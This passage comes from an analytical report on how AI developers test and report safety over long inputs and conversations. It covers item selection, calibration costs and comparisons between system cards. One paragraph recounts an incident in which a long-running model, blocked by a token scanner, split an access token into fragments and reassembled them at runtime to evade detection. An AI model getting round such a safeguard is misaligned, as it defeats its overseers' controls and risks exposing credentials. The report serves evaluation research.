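| Item | b at 1,000 tokens | Information | b at 128,000 tokens | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised request | 0 | 0.56 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Blunt request | −3 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.56 |

An evaluator who selected items at 1,000 tokens would keep the disguised request and drop the blunt one, even though the blunt request is far more informative at 128,000 tokens. Changes in discrimination, like those in the translated maths problems, would mislead the evaluator in the same way.

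Choosing the items with the highest estimated discrimination also favours items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance, even at a single input length. When Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, the top 25 AdvBench items from one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Statistical priors that pulled extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

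Rivera and colleagues say each new setting needs its own calibration. For input length, that means running the full set of items at 128,000 tokens on many models before shortening the test. Calibrating with 100 models and one response per item at all four lengths would take about 5 billion input tokens, or $50,700 at the same price. A short test is therefore worth building if a developer will use it repeatedly, for example on successive versions of a model during training, but it could cost more than it saves if used for a single comparison.

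### How developers test and report long interactions

In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and it has since published results for such conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes a new set of long conversations based on real-world scenarios and chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. The updated GPT-5 scored 91% on a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Because the two tests used different conversations, the higher figure does not show that the model was safer in longer ones.

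In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so if the 50% is a relative gain, the rate could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. It also didn't say how long the conversations were in messages or tokens, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare the results with a test at 1,000 or 128,000 tokens.

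OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures during limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for long periods. Existing evaluations had not captured these failures. In one case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two fragments and reassembled them as the program ran, so the scanner did not detect it. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, and added a monitor that reviews entire sessions.

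OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should match the length of runs in real deployment. The incidents support testing long runs directly, but they don't show how much length itself contributed, because the model was also new and more persistent than its predecessors. OpenAI also didn't report failure rates by run length. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. So some of the failures may have happened because the model lost track of its instructions, rather than because it became less inclined to follow restrictions.

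Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports results for single requests and conversations separately. In the child safety tests without a system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 99.90% of harmful single requests and behaved appropriately throughout 84% of conversations. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, the figures were 99.98% and 100%. The conversations used different material and a simulated user who tried to steer the model, so the 16-point gap without the prompt does not measure the effect of length. In describing these tests, Anthropic does not say how many turns or tokens they contain. Its reviewers observed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and Anthropic lists sustaining judgments over long conversations as an area for improvement.

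Anthropic says the new model's child-safety results for conversations are within the margin of error of those for recent models. Mythos 5 scored 89%, plus or minus 5 points, and the new model scored 84%, plus or minus 6. If these are independent 95% margins, the 90% interval for the drop runs from −1.6 to 11.6 points. With a five-point equivalence margin, the comparison is inconclusive, so it does not show that the two models are equally safe.

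OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports tests that use simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm that adapt to the model's replies. OpenAI calls these conversations extended but does not give their length when describing the test. It also says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting attempts to get around its safeguards, including over longer interactions.

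OpenAI reports the share of a model's messages that are safe, while Anthropic reports the share of conversations without an inappropriate response. If each reply independently has a 99% chance of being safe, OpenAI's measure is 99% at any conversation length, but Anthropic's is 90% for conversations with ten replies and 67% for those with forty. A reader comparing the two figures could conclude that one model is safer when only the counting method differs.

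Scores in successive system cards are also hard to compare. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) also says that Google may update its model cards with new evaluations. To track safety at 128,000 tokens over time, a developer could use some items as anchors, keeping them and their scoring rules unchanged from one card to the next.
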